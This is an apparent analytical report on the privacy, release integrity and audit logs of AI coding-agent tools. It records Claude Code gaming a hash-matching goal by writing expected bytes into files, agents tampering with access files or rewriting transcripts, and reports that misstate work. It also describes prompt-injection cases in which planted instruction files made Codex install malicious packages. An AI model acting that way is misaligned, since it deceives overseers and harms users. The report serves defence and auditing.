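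Gemini CLI has one setting, called usage statistics, that controls all optional data collection. Google's *Terms of Service and Privacy Notice* explains that the setting's effect depends on how the user logs in. A 2025 reply on Google's forum, *Gemini CLI free tier privacy policy*, said that Google collected prompts, related code, output and edits from people who used the free tier with a personal account. Google says it doesn't collect prompts or code from people who use a key from Vertex AI, its business service. Two users with the same program and settings file could therefore give Google very different rights over what they send.

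| Harness | Data sent to the vendor by default, besides model requests | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Usage metrics, error reports, names of sites it fetches | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1`, or `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1` for these, surveys and feedback together; `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` for site names |
| Codex | Usage and health metrics | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` |
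| Gemini CLI | Usage statistics, which vary with the type of account | Turn off usage statistics in the settings file |

Turning off the site check in Claude Code also removes the protection of the blocklist, so it isn't a setting that everyone should change.

Independent traffic recordings can test some of these descriptions. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye decrypted the traffic of seven coding tools between July and September 2025. Where possible, Pye ran each tool with telemetry on, with it off, and with it blocked at the proxy. With telemetry on, Claude Code made almost a thousand telemetry requests totalling 2.4 MB. One published event recorded the successful use of a tool for listing folders, the operating system, the terminal program, and account and organisation identifiers. It contained no code or path, which fits Anthropic's description, but the identifiers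 linked it to a particular customer.

In those tests, Codex sent traffic only to the address that serves the model, and little of it could count as telemetry. By October 2026, The Stochastic Parrot had recorded about 400 KB of Codex metrics going to a different address. The metrics contained names but no file contents, as OpenAI's documentation says. The 2025 recordings no longer accurately show what Codex sends.

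Traffic recordings can also reveal recipients that the documentation leaves out. McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* lists usage metrics going to Datadog, a monitoring company. Anthropic's May page names Sentry but not Datadog. The data may be harmless, but a company that must list every outside firm receiving its data would want to know about Datadog.

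### What outside methods can show

A wire capture with a decrypting proxy gives the most direct evidence of what a harness sends. It can show the address, time, size and contents of each request. Users can also check specific design details this way. McCanna wanted to know whether Claude Code's web tool fetches pages from the user's machine or through Anthropic, and the capture showed a request going directly from the machine to the site. The site therefore receives the user's network address, and the tool may be able to reach internal pages closed to the public.

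The main practical difficulty is making sure all the traffic passes through the proxy. Some parts of the tools ignored the proxy settings, so Pye routed everything through the proxy at the network level. McCanna explains that ordinary capture tools on Linux record a network connection that every program shares, and can't select a single process. Putting the harness in a network namespace solves this by giving it and the programs it starts a private connection.

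Certificate pinning can prevent the proxy from reading traffic. A program that pins accepts only a certificate its developers chose in advance, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the user has told the computer to trust it. Grok Build didn't do this when cereblab tested it, and Pye decrypted the other tools' traffic after some trial and error, but a vendor could add pinning in any release. A harness could also encrypt data before putting it in a request, and the proxy would then record only the encrypted block. Codex already sends the model's hidden reasoning back to OpenAI in such a block.

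A firewall log is easier to collect than decrypted traffic but reveals less. It records which servers the machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Site names are usually visible without decryption because programs look them up and send them in plain text when they connect. The log could therefore reveal an unexpected recipient, such as Datadog.

Checking server names and upload sizes would have been much less useful for Grok Build, because most of the recorded uploads went to the same server name as the model requests. A five-gigabyte upload would have stood out, but the smaller project's bundle was only about 152 KB. In Pye's tests, most of Claude Code's ordinary requests to its model were 200 to 300 KB, so a user looking only at sizes would have had no reason to suspect that bundle. A proxy that allows or blocks whole sites would also have let it through, because it went to the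 same server name as the model's traffic.

Blocked traffic can be misleading too. When Pye blocked Gemini CLI's telemetry, the program made over a hundred more attempts, and the amount it tried to send rose about 150-fold. None of that data reached Google, but a log that counted attempts would suggest a huge upload.

The third method is tracing inside the operating system. On Linux, an eBPF program can record each time a process starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. The trace can follow the harness and every process it starts, which avoids the mistake that `nettop` led to, where a second process did the uploading. In the earlier `npm test` example, the trace would show the script opening the SSH key and then contacting a server.

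An eBPF trace can sometimes also capture contents, by recording data as the program passes it to its encryption library. Pinning doesn't prevent this, because the data isn't encrypted yet. But many programs include their own copy of the library, and the tracer has to find the right function inside it, which can become harder after an update. Without the contents, a record that a process read every file and later contacted the vendor doesn't prove that it sent the files. Git, for example, can read a whole repository for legitimate reasons.

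| Method | What it would have recorded for Grok Build's 152 KB bundle |
|---|---|
| Firewall log | A connection to the model's server, with an unremarkable amount of data |
| Wire capture with decryption | The storage address and the complete bundle |
| eBPF trace | The processes that read the repository and made the connection, and the bundle itself if the tracer can read data before encryption |

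All three methods are better at proving that something happens than that it never happens. Suppose a harness uploaded projects in one session out of ten, at random. Three runs in a row would still show no upload 73% of the time (0.9³), and it would take 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If a remote flag turns the upload on only for certain accounts, a thousand runs on another account would not reveal it. Tests of Grok Build gave opposite results within days, with the same program on the same machine. A useful test therefore uses the user's normal account and settings, and the user has to repeat it after updates.

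None of these methods shows what happens after data reaches the server, such as how long the vendor keeps it, who reads it, or whether deleted copies are really gone. Axios reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, even though several business customers had zero-retention agreements. A wire capture could look the same before and after that change.

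## Whether the running program is the published source

A wire capture shows what an installed harness sent on one occasion. The source code can show what else the harness can do, but only if the vendor built the installed program from that source. Most users install either a compiled binary, which is very hard to read, or a compressed JavaScript bundle, which isn't much easier. Anyone who can change that file before it reaches the user's disk can make the program do things that even a careful reading of the source wouldn't reveal.

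dfetch's *Verify release integrity*, a guide for users of a small open-source tool, lists what people take on trust when they install a program: that it matches the published source, that the official build process made it, and that the tests passed first. Checking such claims takes several techniques. People often confuse them because most of them involve a signature of some kind.

### What a signature, an attestation, a rebuild and a log each show

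A signature shows who published a file. The publisher computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved that exact file. The signature contains no information about the source code. Anyone who steals the private key can also use it to sign any file.

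A provenance attestation shows where a file was built and from what. Many projects build their releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs developers' build scripts (called workflows) on GitHub's machines. The service can sign a statement that gives the file's hash, the repository, the workflow and the commit, which is a snapshot of the source identified by its own hash. According to Microsoft's *Release Verification*, a guide for one of the company's open-source projects, a successful check confirms that an authorised workflow produced the file, that a public log recorded the signing, and that nobody has changed the file since. The user still has to trust the build service and everything the workflow used.

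If a build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it from the same source, environment and instructions and get an identical file. Users can therefore compare the vendor's file with one that someone independent of the vendor built, without having to trust the build service.

A vendor, or somebody who has hacked or coerced it, could also send one person a special version with a valid signature. To guard against this, the publisher adds the hash of every release to a public log that can only grow. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. Proving that a release is in a log of a billion entries then takes only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. If the installer refuses any file that isn't in the log, an attacker can still target one person but has to leave a permanent public record,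 which helps only if somebody checks it.

### How developers make two builds identical

Two people who compile the same source usually get different files, for mundane reasons. The Reproducible Builds project has worked since the mid-2010s to eliminate the causes of these differences. Cascadian and Lamb (2025) explain in *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* that its founders started the project in response to disclosures about global surveillance, and that it now has more than 300 contributors across 40 software projects.

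Differences between tools are the most obvious cause. Two versions of a compiler can translate the same line differently, so the project has to specify the exact version of the compiler, the linker and every library, ideally by hash.

Many build tools also write the current time into the file they produce, so two builds of the same source made a second apart differ. To prevent this, developers have the tools use a fixed date instead, usually that of the last change to the source.

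Compilers also record the folder that held the source, because it is useful in error messages. If Alice builds in `/home/alice/codex` and Bob in `/home/bob/codex`, their compiled programs differ unless the build script substitutes a neutral path. The programs can also differ because an operating system can list the files in a folder in any order, so the script has to sort them first.

Once the build is stable, independent rebuilders can check a release. They each download the source for that version, build it on their own machine, and sign and publish the hash of the result. A user compares the published hashes with the hash of their own download. If five strangers in different countries got the same hash as the user, an attacker who tampered with the file would have had to compromise all five machines in the same way, or something they all had in common. A mismatch is weaker evidence of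 tampering, because it usually means that someone's compiler was a version behind.

Signatures make it harder to compare a rebuilt program with the official one, because Apple and Microsoft both put a program's signature inside the program file. A rebuilder doesn't have the vendor's private key, so the two files can't match until the rebuilder strips the signature from the official file or the vendor publishes the signature separately.

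### Bitcoin Core as an example

The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running a Bitcoin node, have a strong reason to do all this, because a tampered release could steal users' money and nobody could reverse the payments. They build releases with Guix, which assembles a tightly controlled set of tools from source. Several developers build each version separately, then sign and publish the hashes they get.

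All the builders still have Guix itself in common. In *Matching Hashes*, 0xB10C (2026) tested how much that matters by building Bitcoin Core 31.0 with Nix, a similar system with its own packages, patches and tools. In May 2026, the Nix build of the main program, `bitcoind`, for Linux was identical to the official one (both SHA-256 hashes begin with `dae69848`). 0xB10C concludes that the reproducibility comes from Bitcoin Core's build process, not only from Guix's environment.

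That conclusion is probably right, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The work had been an unfinished side project for three years when 0xB10C gave it to Claude Code, with the matching hash as the goal. The agent had access to the log and some intermediate files from an official Guix build. It produced about 80 commits, which 0xB10C hasn't reviewed, and it got past some obstacles by writing the expected bytes directly into the file. The replaced bytes that 0xB10C mentions are labels in a system library and a checksum for debugging data, so they probably don't matter much. But even a build script that only downloaded the official file would produce a matching hash, so somebody has to read the script before the match counts as independent confirmation.

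The Nix build also covers only one program on one platform. Matching the other programs, and the macOS and Windows versions, remains to be done.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an attack that defeats both source review and ordinary rebuilding. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this. So the attacker adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the alterations from the source.

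The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the compiler's binary still contains the attack and passes it on to every later version that people build with it. Rebuilding doesn't help if everyone uses the same compiler, because they all get the same compromised file with the same hash.

David A. Wheeler's answer, which Wheeler published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. It needs another compiler that can handle the same source. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, T the other compiler, and C(s, X) the file that compiler X makes from s. The tester builds twice:

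stage 1 = C(s, T)

stage 2 = C(s, stage 1)

Stage 1 won't have the same bytes as A, because T translates code in its own way. But if A is a faithful translation of s, it should behave the same as stage 1, so both should produce the same file when they compile s. If A was also built by compiling s with itself, then A = C(s, A), so stage 2 should be identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains something that isn't in s, stage 2 will normally lack it, and the two files won't match.

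T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It could even contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor wouldn't put the same attack into stage 2. The test requires deterministic compilation, so a tester needs to take some of the same precautions as someone making a reproducible build.

The problem applies to harnesses because Codex and Grok Build are written mostly in Rust, and the Rust compiler is itself written in Rust. But stolen passwords and tokens are a more urgent concern for users, since they were enough to compromise the agent tools described below without involving a compiler.

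### The commit missing from Grok Build's repository

Grok Build is a simple example of the gap between published source and the running program. The company published the code in July 2026. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* reports that the official macOS program, downloaded after that release, listed `ab5ebf69acec` as the source commit for version 0.2.102, but the public repository contained no such commit.

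There is an innocent explanation. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the repository's introductory file, the public repository is a copy of part of a private one that also holds the company's other software. A commit's hash depends on the whole snapshot and the history before it, so the private commit and its public copy can't have the same hash. The public history also started from scratch, and Willison found only one commit on the day of the release.

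The company tried to connect the two with a file called `SOURCE_REV`, which gives the private commit that each public copy came from. The company added a note about this file on 16 July, when it updated the public code to version 0.2.101, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks software releases. But the value in `SOURCE_REV` didn't match the commit in the 0.2.102 program either.

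A match would have been useful, but only as the company's own statement that the two corresponded. Outsiders can't open the private repository to check. Apple's code-signing system shows that the company distributed the program, which nobody doubted. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* also notes that the repository had no release tags linking installers to commits, no attestations and no complete recipe for a reproducible build. The article does not treat any of this as evidence of tampering.

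Version 0.2.93, which cereblab recorded uploading whole projects, also came from a commit that isn't in the public history. Nobody can therefore use the public repository to see exactly what the company changed after the incident.

Later releases don't appear to have closed the gap. The company updated the public code to version 1.0.3 on 12 August and updated it again on 10 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src e5fd4816d432* (2026) and SpaceXAI's project list on GitHub. The notes on the August update describe details as small as the label beside a progress spinner, but they mention neither attestation nor any way to match a program to its source. Brethof AI checked version 1.0.52 on 15 October, 64 days and 49 version numbers after the August update. The company was still updating the public code only every few weeks, so if it released even half of those versions, it probably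 never published the source for most of the ones it released.

SpaceXAI could avoid the question of commit names by making the build reproducible, so that anyone could compile the public code and compare the result with the official program. The published instructions already fix the Rust compiler version, which is part of what a reproducible build needs. But they allow the build to use whatever copy of the `protoc` tool is already on the machine, and the company doesn't test Windows builds from the public code. For now, users who want to run the code they have read can build it themselves, a benefit of the release that people who use the official installer don't get.

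### What Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode offer

Users can install all four harnesses through npm, which signs every package it serves. The command `npm audit signatures` checks those signatures, along with any provenance attestations. npm's signature shows that the file is the one npm accepted, but not that the vendor meant to publish it.

Codex has the best evidence of the four. OpenAI builds it on GitHub Actions from the public repository. As of early 2026, the release workflow signed the Linux programs through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to the workflow that made it. The workflow also published the npm package through Trusted Publishing, which lets a named workflow publish without a stored password and normally attaches an attestation.

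Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that a flaw in Trusted Publishing exposed more than 1,500 packages with a combined 10 million downloads. Trusted Publishing is still a clear improvement on passwords that a thief can copy and use anywhere.

Anthropic signs Claude Code's macOS and Windows programs and publishes hashes for its releases, so users can confirm that they have Anthropic's file. They can't verify much more, because the source is closed. An attestation could name the commit a release was built from, but nobody outside Anthropic could read that commit. Anthropic could let an auditor rebuild releases under a confidentiality agreement and publish the resulting hashes. Users would then have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer be relying on Anthropic alone.

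Gemini CLI and OpenCode are open source, so anyone can build them and compare the result with the released program. It is less clear how consistently either project attaches attestations to its releases, so it makes sense to run the npm command on the installed version.

None of the four seems to have a group of independent rebuilders like Bitcoin Core's. Harnesses change much more often than Bitcoin Core does, so rebuilders would have to automate nearly everything. But the Nix experiment suggests that making a build reproducible has become much cheaper. An agent did most of the work using about a week and a half of an ordinary subscription's allowance, and better models are now available. Lack of labour is therefore a weaker excuse for vendors than it was two years ago.

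### Compromised releases of agent tools

Attackers have tampered with several agent tools since 2025. They got in at different points, and the point of entry largely determines which assurance would have detected the tampering.

In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, an extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant to the VS Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the build configuration had excessive permissions. The attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it. The malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

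This release would have passed all four checks. Amazon had published it and built it from the real repository with its own build process. Anyone who rebuilt it would have got the same file, malicious code included, and every user received that file. Detecting the malicious code required reading the change, which outsiders could do because the repository was public. dfetch publishes another kind of attestation that would be more relevant, recording that mandatory code review and other protections were in force when a change entered the main version of the source.

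The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, bypassed its published source code. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with an added instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's machine. OpenClaw isn't malicious, but the attacker could have chosen software that was. Cline's developers published a corrected version about eight hours later, and they say the extensions for VS Code and JetBrains were never affected.

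Users' installers would have caught this if they had required an attestation, because the attacker published directly instead of through Cline's build process. Cline's developers have since moved publishing to GitHub Actions with provenance. A rebuild would also have caught it, but only if the rebuilder compared the whole package. According to Miggo's copy of the advisory, the attacker changed only `package.json`, and the program file was identical to the one in the legitimate version 2.2.3.

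For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's own marketplace for editor extensions served a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that an attacker had modified without touching Anthropic's systems. The malicious code sent the attacker details such as the user's name and email address. It also tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's machine, but on most machines this failed because it required administrator rights. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 at most.

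The attack had started at another company. *An update on our recent security incident*, which Cursor published two weeks later, traces it to an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI company. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's account of the last step, in which the attacker used a credential from the exposed data to place the copies "directly on the cache" that served the marketplace.

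Cursor's editor could have stopped this attack by accepting the extension only if it was signed with Anthropic's own key, which the attacker didn't have. Instead, the file appeared in the marketplace under Anthropic's official account. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) infers that this account was the only checkpoint between users and the malicious version, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. Outsiders couldn't have rebuilt the extension from source, but the editor would have caught the malicious version if it had checked a log of Anthropic's genuine releases.

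The most instructive case for Codex is research rather than an attack on users. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how an attacker could get from a public bug report to Codex's npm package. Text in the report could mislead an AI agent that OpenAI used to label bug reports. The attacker could then escape the agent's sandbox and reach the cache of files that GitHub keeps between builds.

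If the official workflow had used a poisoned cache, it would have built and attested a malicious file from clean source. The attestation would still have named the right repository and commit. An independent rebuilder with a clean machine and no access to that cache would have got a different hash.

This weakness of attestations has shown up in practice. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of a popular code generator in August, all with valid provenance.

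| Case | Signature | Provenance attestation | Reproducible build | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | No | No | No | No |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Only if Cline signed with a key kept apart from the npm token | Yes, if the installer required one | Yes, if rebuilders compared the whole package | Would have alerted Cline to a release it hadn't made |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace | Yes, if the editor required Anthropic's own | Yes, if the editor required one | Not for outsiders, because the source is closed | Yes, if only Anthropic could add releases and the editor checked |
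| Possible attack on Codex's build | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of the "yes" entries depend on software that refuses to install a file that fails a check. Few people will compare hashes by hand before every update. In October, the malicious extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it.

### What identical files leave open

If a user's copy of Codex matches several independent rebuilds, that result holds only until the next update. The user has to repeat the check after each update or stop the program from updating itself. Grok Build has a variable for disabling automatic updates, `GROK_DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`, but according to Tech Dev Notes, values such as `0` and `off` count as leaving it unset, so updates continue.

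Remote flags can still make two identical copies behave differently, because the hash doesn't cover the values the server sends. A vendor could record its flag values in the same kind of public log as its releases. Users could then at least see which combinations existed and whether their copy had received an unusual one.

The check also does not cover files that the harness loads at run time, including extensions, settings and the instruction files that developers keep in project folders for agents. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file found in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings, connect to a tool server the attacker chose and install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that in more than 90% of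 the researchers' attempts to reproduce the attack, Codex ran the program the file specified.

The researchers wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of their tests, Claude Code changed its settings as instructed and sent its requests to a server the researchers controlled. This worked without changing either harness's code, so both would have passed a comparison of hashes before and after.

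The vendor's server is even harder to check because the user never receives its program. The server can add instructions to the prompt, choose the model and store what it receives. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for its phones, is a partial solution. Apple records the software for these servers in a public log, and a phone will send data only to a server that can show it is running a logged version. Researchers can inspect that software, but they still depend on Apple's hardware to report correctly which version is running.

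## Records of agent actions that the user can read

Users who know exactly which program is running still need a record of what it did in a particular session. All the major harnesses keep a log, but a long, detailed log can still be poor evidence.

An audit record is a log that people can rely on when they disagree about what happened. It needs four properties:

- It is complete, so it includes every action, even those that failed or that the harness refused.
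- The user can read every entry without the vendor's help.
- It attributes each entry to the person, agent or program really responsible for it.
- It is protected from alteration, so nobody can change an entry later without leaving a trace.

Real logs fall short on each of these. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) reports missing entries in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 28 logs from runs with GPT-5.5, 19 had gaps like this. Everything in those logs was true, but a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

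Events other than tool calls are also worth recording. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes logging when a harness shortens a conversation, reorganises the agent's stored memories or returns to an earlier state. Any of these can change what the agent does next.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes misattribution in a system shared by several customers. In twelve trials, an agent obtained another customer's data by tampering with a file that set whose data it could access. A log that identifies actors by their credentials attributes this access to the victim. One blameless agent appeared to have obeyed a planted instruction because it had inherited another agent's leak. According to the paper, most production logs have this weakness.

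An agent in bypass mode can rewrite its own transcript. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the harness trusts the transcript when the user resumes the session, so an edited one can mislead the agent as well as the user.

### The agent's account and the screen

The message at the end of a turn is not an audit record. The model could write "I added the architecture.md you asked for", OpenAI's example of such a message, whether or not the file exists. The harness's log entry for the edit is better evidence, and the file itself is better still.

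Researchers have started to assess records of an agent's actions separately from the agent's own reports. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) scores coding agents on an "evidence trail" of what the user authorised, what the agent did and what it checked. It also compares agents' reports with the results of tests the agents never see. A mismatch shows that the report was wrong, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

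The screen shows a third, necessarily short version of events. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) collected 45 real coding sessions containing 20,577 tool executions, about 457 per session. Few people would read all of that as it scrolled past, so a condensed display is reasonable, provided the log keeps what the display leaves out.

### How Codex came to encrypt instructions to subagents

Until June 2026, Codex's local log contained the instructions that a main agent gave its subagents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* gives a sample entry: "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change that replaced this text with ciphertext in version 2 of the subagent system but left version 1 unchanged.

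The change affects three types of message. `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it a task, `send_message` passes information to an existing agent, and `followup_task` gives an agent more work. According to Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, Codex used to store the text of all three in a field called `content`. Codex now leaves that field empty and puts the ciphertext in `encrypted_content`.

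The encrypted text makes a round trip through the user's machine:

1. The main agent's model, running on OpenAI's server, writes the instruction.
2. The server encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to Codex.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in its log and starts the subagent.
4. Codex sends the same ciphertext back with the subagent's request.
5. The server decrypts it, and the subagent's model reads the instruction.

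Codex has no key, so its open-source code can't recover the text. A wire capture would contain only the ciphertext too.

Much of the subagent's work stays readable, including its tool calls, commands, output, code changes and final result. The log also shows that the main agent started a subagent. But on 14 July OpenAI merged a second change, which removed the task text from `list_agents`, the command that lists the agents in a session.

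The encryption first appeared in Codex version 0.138.0, on 8 June. It became much harder to avoid on 14 July, when the model catalogue in version 0.144.4 made version 2 of the subagent system mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, stayed on version 1.

GPT-5.5's status was less clear. On 4 July a user reported that the model forced version 2 even when version 2 was disabled. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* says OpenAI had apparently switched GPT-5.5 back by mid-July, but Vaughan still lists version 2 as forced for that model. Both could have been right at different times, since OpenAI can change a catalogue entry without a new release.

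### Who deleted the wrong file?

Suppose a user asks Codex to remove a project's old export code, which is in `export_old.py`. The main agent gives the job to a subagent, which deletes `export.py`, a file the project still needs.

The main agent may have named the wrong file, or it may have named the right one and the subagent made the mistake. The table shows what the log could contain in each case.

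| Log entry | If the instruction was wrong | If the execution was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Remove the old export code" | "Remove the old export code" |
| Instruction to the subagent | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Subagent's command | `rm export.py` | `rm export.py` |
| Subagent's closing message | "I removed the old exporter" | "I removed the old exporter" |

Before June, the second row would have shown "Delete export.py" or "Delete export_old.py", and the user would have known immediately which one it was. Now the log looks the same whichever file the agent deleted.

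The remedy depends on the answer. If the subagent misread a correct instruction, the user might choose a stronger model for subagents or limit which files they can change. If the instruction was wrong, the user needs to look at what the main agent had read. The main agent might have misunderstood the request, or a downloaded file might have contained a planted instruction to delete `export.py`.

The user can still look for circumstantial evidence. If the subagent opened `export_old.py`, checked that nothing used it and then deleted `export.py`, it probably deleted the wrong file by mistake. If it went straight to `export.py`, the error more likely came from the instruction. The user could also ask the main agent what instruction it wrote, but the reply would be another account from the model.

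A user who could read the instruction still couldn't always tell which agent was at fault. "Delete the old exporter" is ambiguous, so both agents might share the blame. A main agent can also pass on part of its own conversation, so the subagent may have been following something else it read there.

Encryption also prevents a user or a local program from reading an instruction such as "Delete export.py" and stopping the subagent before it runs anything. They can still block the `rm` command, but only if they recognise it as a mistake without seeing the task it came from.

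### The complaint and the proposed fix

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat, complained in *Regression*, issue 28058 on Codex's public tracker, that the change removed the readable audit trail of tasks.

*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a proposal Remizov made to OpenAI. The subagent would still receive ciphertext, but Codex would also save a readable copy of the task in the local history and the session's other records. To show that this could work, Remizov built a modified version of Codex with three settings: encrypted, encrypted with a readable copy, and plain text. It limits each message to 8 KiB so that the records don't grow without bound.

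The proposal would have solved the deleted-file puzzle in most cases, but Codex can't decrypt the instruction, so it can't check that the readable copy matches what the subagent received. If the main agent's model writes the text twice, the versions could differ, either by mistake or because the model followed a planted instruction to disguise one of them. OpenAI's server could compare the versions or produce the copy itself, but the user would have to trust the server to do so. The plain-text setting avoids this problem because the log then holds the same text that the subagent receives.

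In the meantime, Vaughan suggests that users choose Luna or run two ordinary Codex sessions and pass the instruction between them in a file, and that employers restrict staff to models that use version 1. Vaughan also offers a hook script that logs each instruction before the subagent starts, but warns that it may capture only ciphertext. That seems almost certain, since the server encrypts the text before Codex receives it.

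Vaughan (2026) found no official reply from OpenAI in the issue as of 27 July. It was also unclear in July whether OpenAI kept readable copies in its Compliance Platform, where business customers can get Codex activity logs.

The best evidence for the situation in December is the current documentation for OpenAI's API, which offers a hosted version of the same system. OpenAI lists the hosted version as a beta feature for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. Messages between agents are still encrypted, including those from a subagent back to the main agent, but the sender, recipient and task name are readable. OpenAI also publishes the standing instructions it adds for each agent, though developers can't edit or remove them.

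So OpenAI has kept the encrypted design and extended it to newer models. These documents don't cover the Codex program itself, where a readable copy could exist without any change to the API. Still, there is no sign that OpenAI has accepted Remizov's proposal.

### Encrypted reasoning and compressed history

Codex's log already contained two kinds of ciphertext, the model's reasoning and the compressed history of long conversations. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the first kind in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* and found that Anthropic, like OpenAI, sends encrypted blocks of reasoning to the user's program, which sends them back. A server that hasn't kept the conversation between requests can then recover the model's earlier reasoning without letting the user read it.

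Green couldn't alter a block without causing an error. But an unaltered block from one account also worked in another, so each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When Green copied the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, the model produced the number without being asked for it. In August 2026, Green added that European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

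This affects anyone who shares a session log. The owner can't search an encrypted block for passwords or personal data, but somebody else may be able to get a model to reveal some of its contents. People who post logs in public bug reports should consider removing these blocks first.

Compressing the session history can prevent the user from finding out why an agent broke an instruction. Suppose the user says early in a session that the agent must never delete files, and it deletes one three hours later. The user may still have the original message in the log, but they can't read the compressed version the model was working from, so they can't tell whether the model ignored the rule or no longer had it.

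*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting subagent messages crosses a line that encrypting reasoning did not, because reasoning stays within one model while an instruction makes another agent act. This distinction is useful for auditing. When an agent decides to delete a file itself, the user can't read its reasoning but can read the resulting command. When it delegates the deletion, its action is the instruction to the subagent, which is now hidden too.

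Users may also lose the readable summaries that usually substitute for the reasoning, since OpenAI's API doesn't support them when the multi-agent feature is on. Hyrax (2026), a company that sells code-review tools, quotes a Codex user who had relied on the model's visible thinking to work out where a session went wrong and could no longer do so.

### Why OpenAI might hide these messages

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it said it hid the model's reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly to keep the option of monitoring the model's unedited thoughts. It has not said why it encrypts subagent messages, so any explanation is a guess.

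Many Codex users suspect that OpenAI wants to stop rivals from training models on its agents' instructions. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, of training its GLM-5.2 model on output from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The users' theory fits the decision to leave instructions readable only for the smallest GPT-5.6 model, as well as the measures against copying that outsiders reported in Claude Code's source. But the protection is only partial, because rivals can still record everything else the subagents do.

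The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible reason, because OpenAI already encrypts some data so that it can pass between requests without being stored in readable form on its servers. This explanation is less convincing because the user's machine was already carrying these messages in plain text, as it still does for ordinary prompts, and OpenAI could avoid storing them without preventing the user from reading them.

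Encryption might also protect against tampering, such as malware on the user's machine changing "review the login code" to "delete the login code" before the subagent receives the message. But the server could also detect tampering in readable text by attaching a cryptographic code to it. Green's experiments suggest that encryption alone wouldn't stop someone from reusing an old message in the wrong session, unless OpenAI handles these messages differently from reasoning.

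The protocol may be unfinished, which would explain its bugs but not why OpenAI chose encryption or made an unfinished system mandatory for its larger models. OpenAI still labels the hosted version a beta, and The Decoder reports that some subagents couldn't decrypt their instructions, even when both agents used the same model.

The most likely motive seems to be to prevent copying. That is a legitimate commercial interest, but the instructions also direct programs that can change the user's files, and OpenAI hasn't explained why the commercial interest should take priority.

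### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code's records are more open on this point. The transcripts that users can agree to share with Anthropic include subagents' conversations, so those conversations are on the user's machine. A subagent's conversation normally begins with the task it received, so in the deleted-file example, the user could open the conversation and read the first message.

The screen condenses subagents' work, but a user who wants the details can find them in the transcript. Green found that Anthropic's models also return their reasoning as encrypted blocks, so users can't read all of a model's reasoning in either product. Because Claude Code writes its own transcripts, a readable one may still be incomplete or altered.

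### Checking a log against a second one

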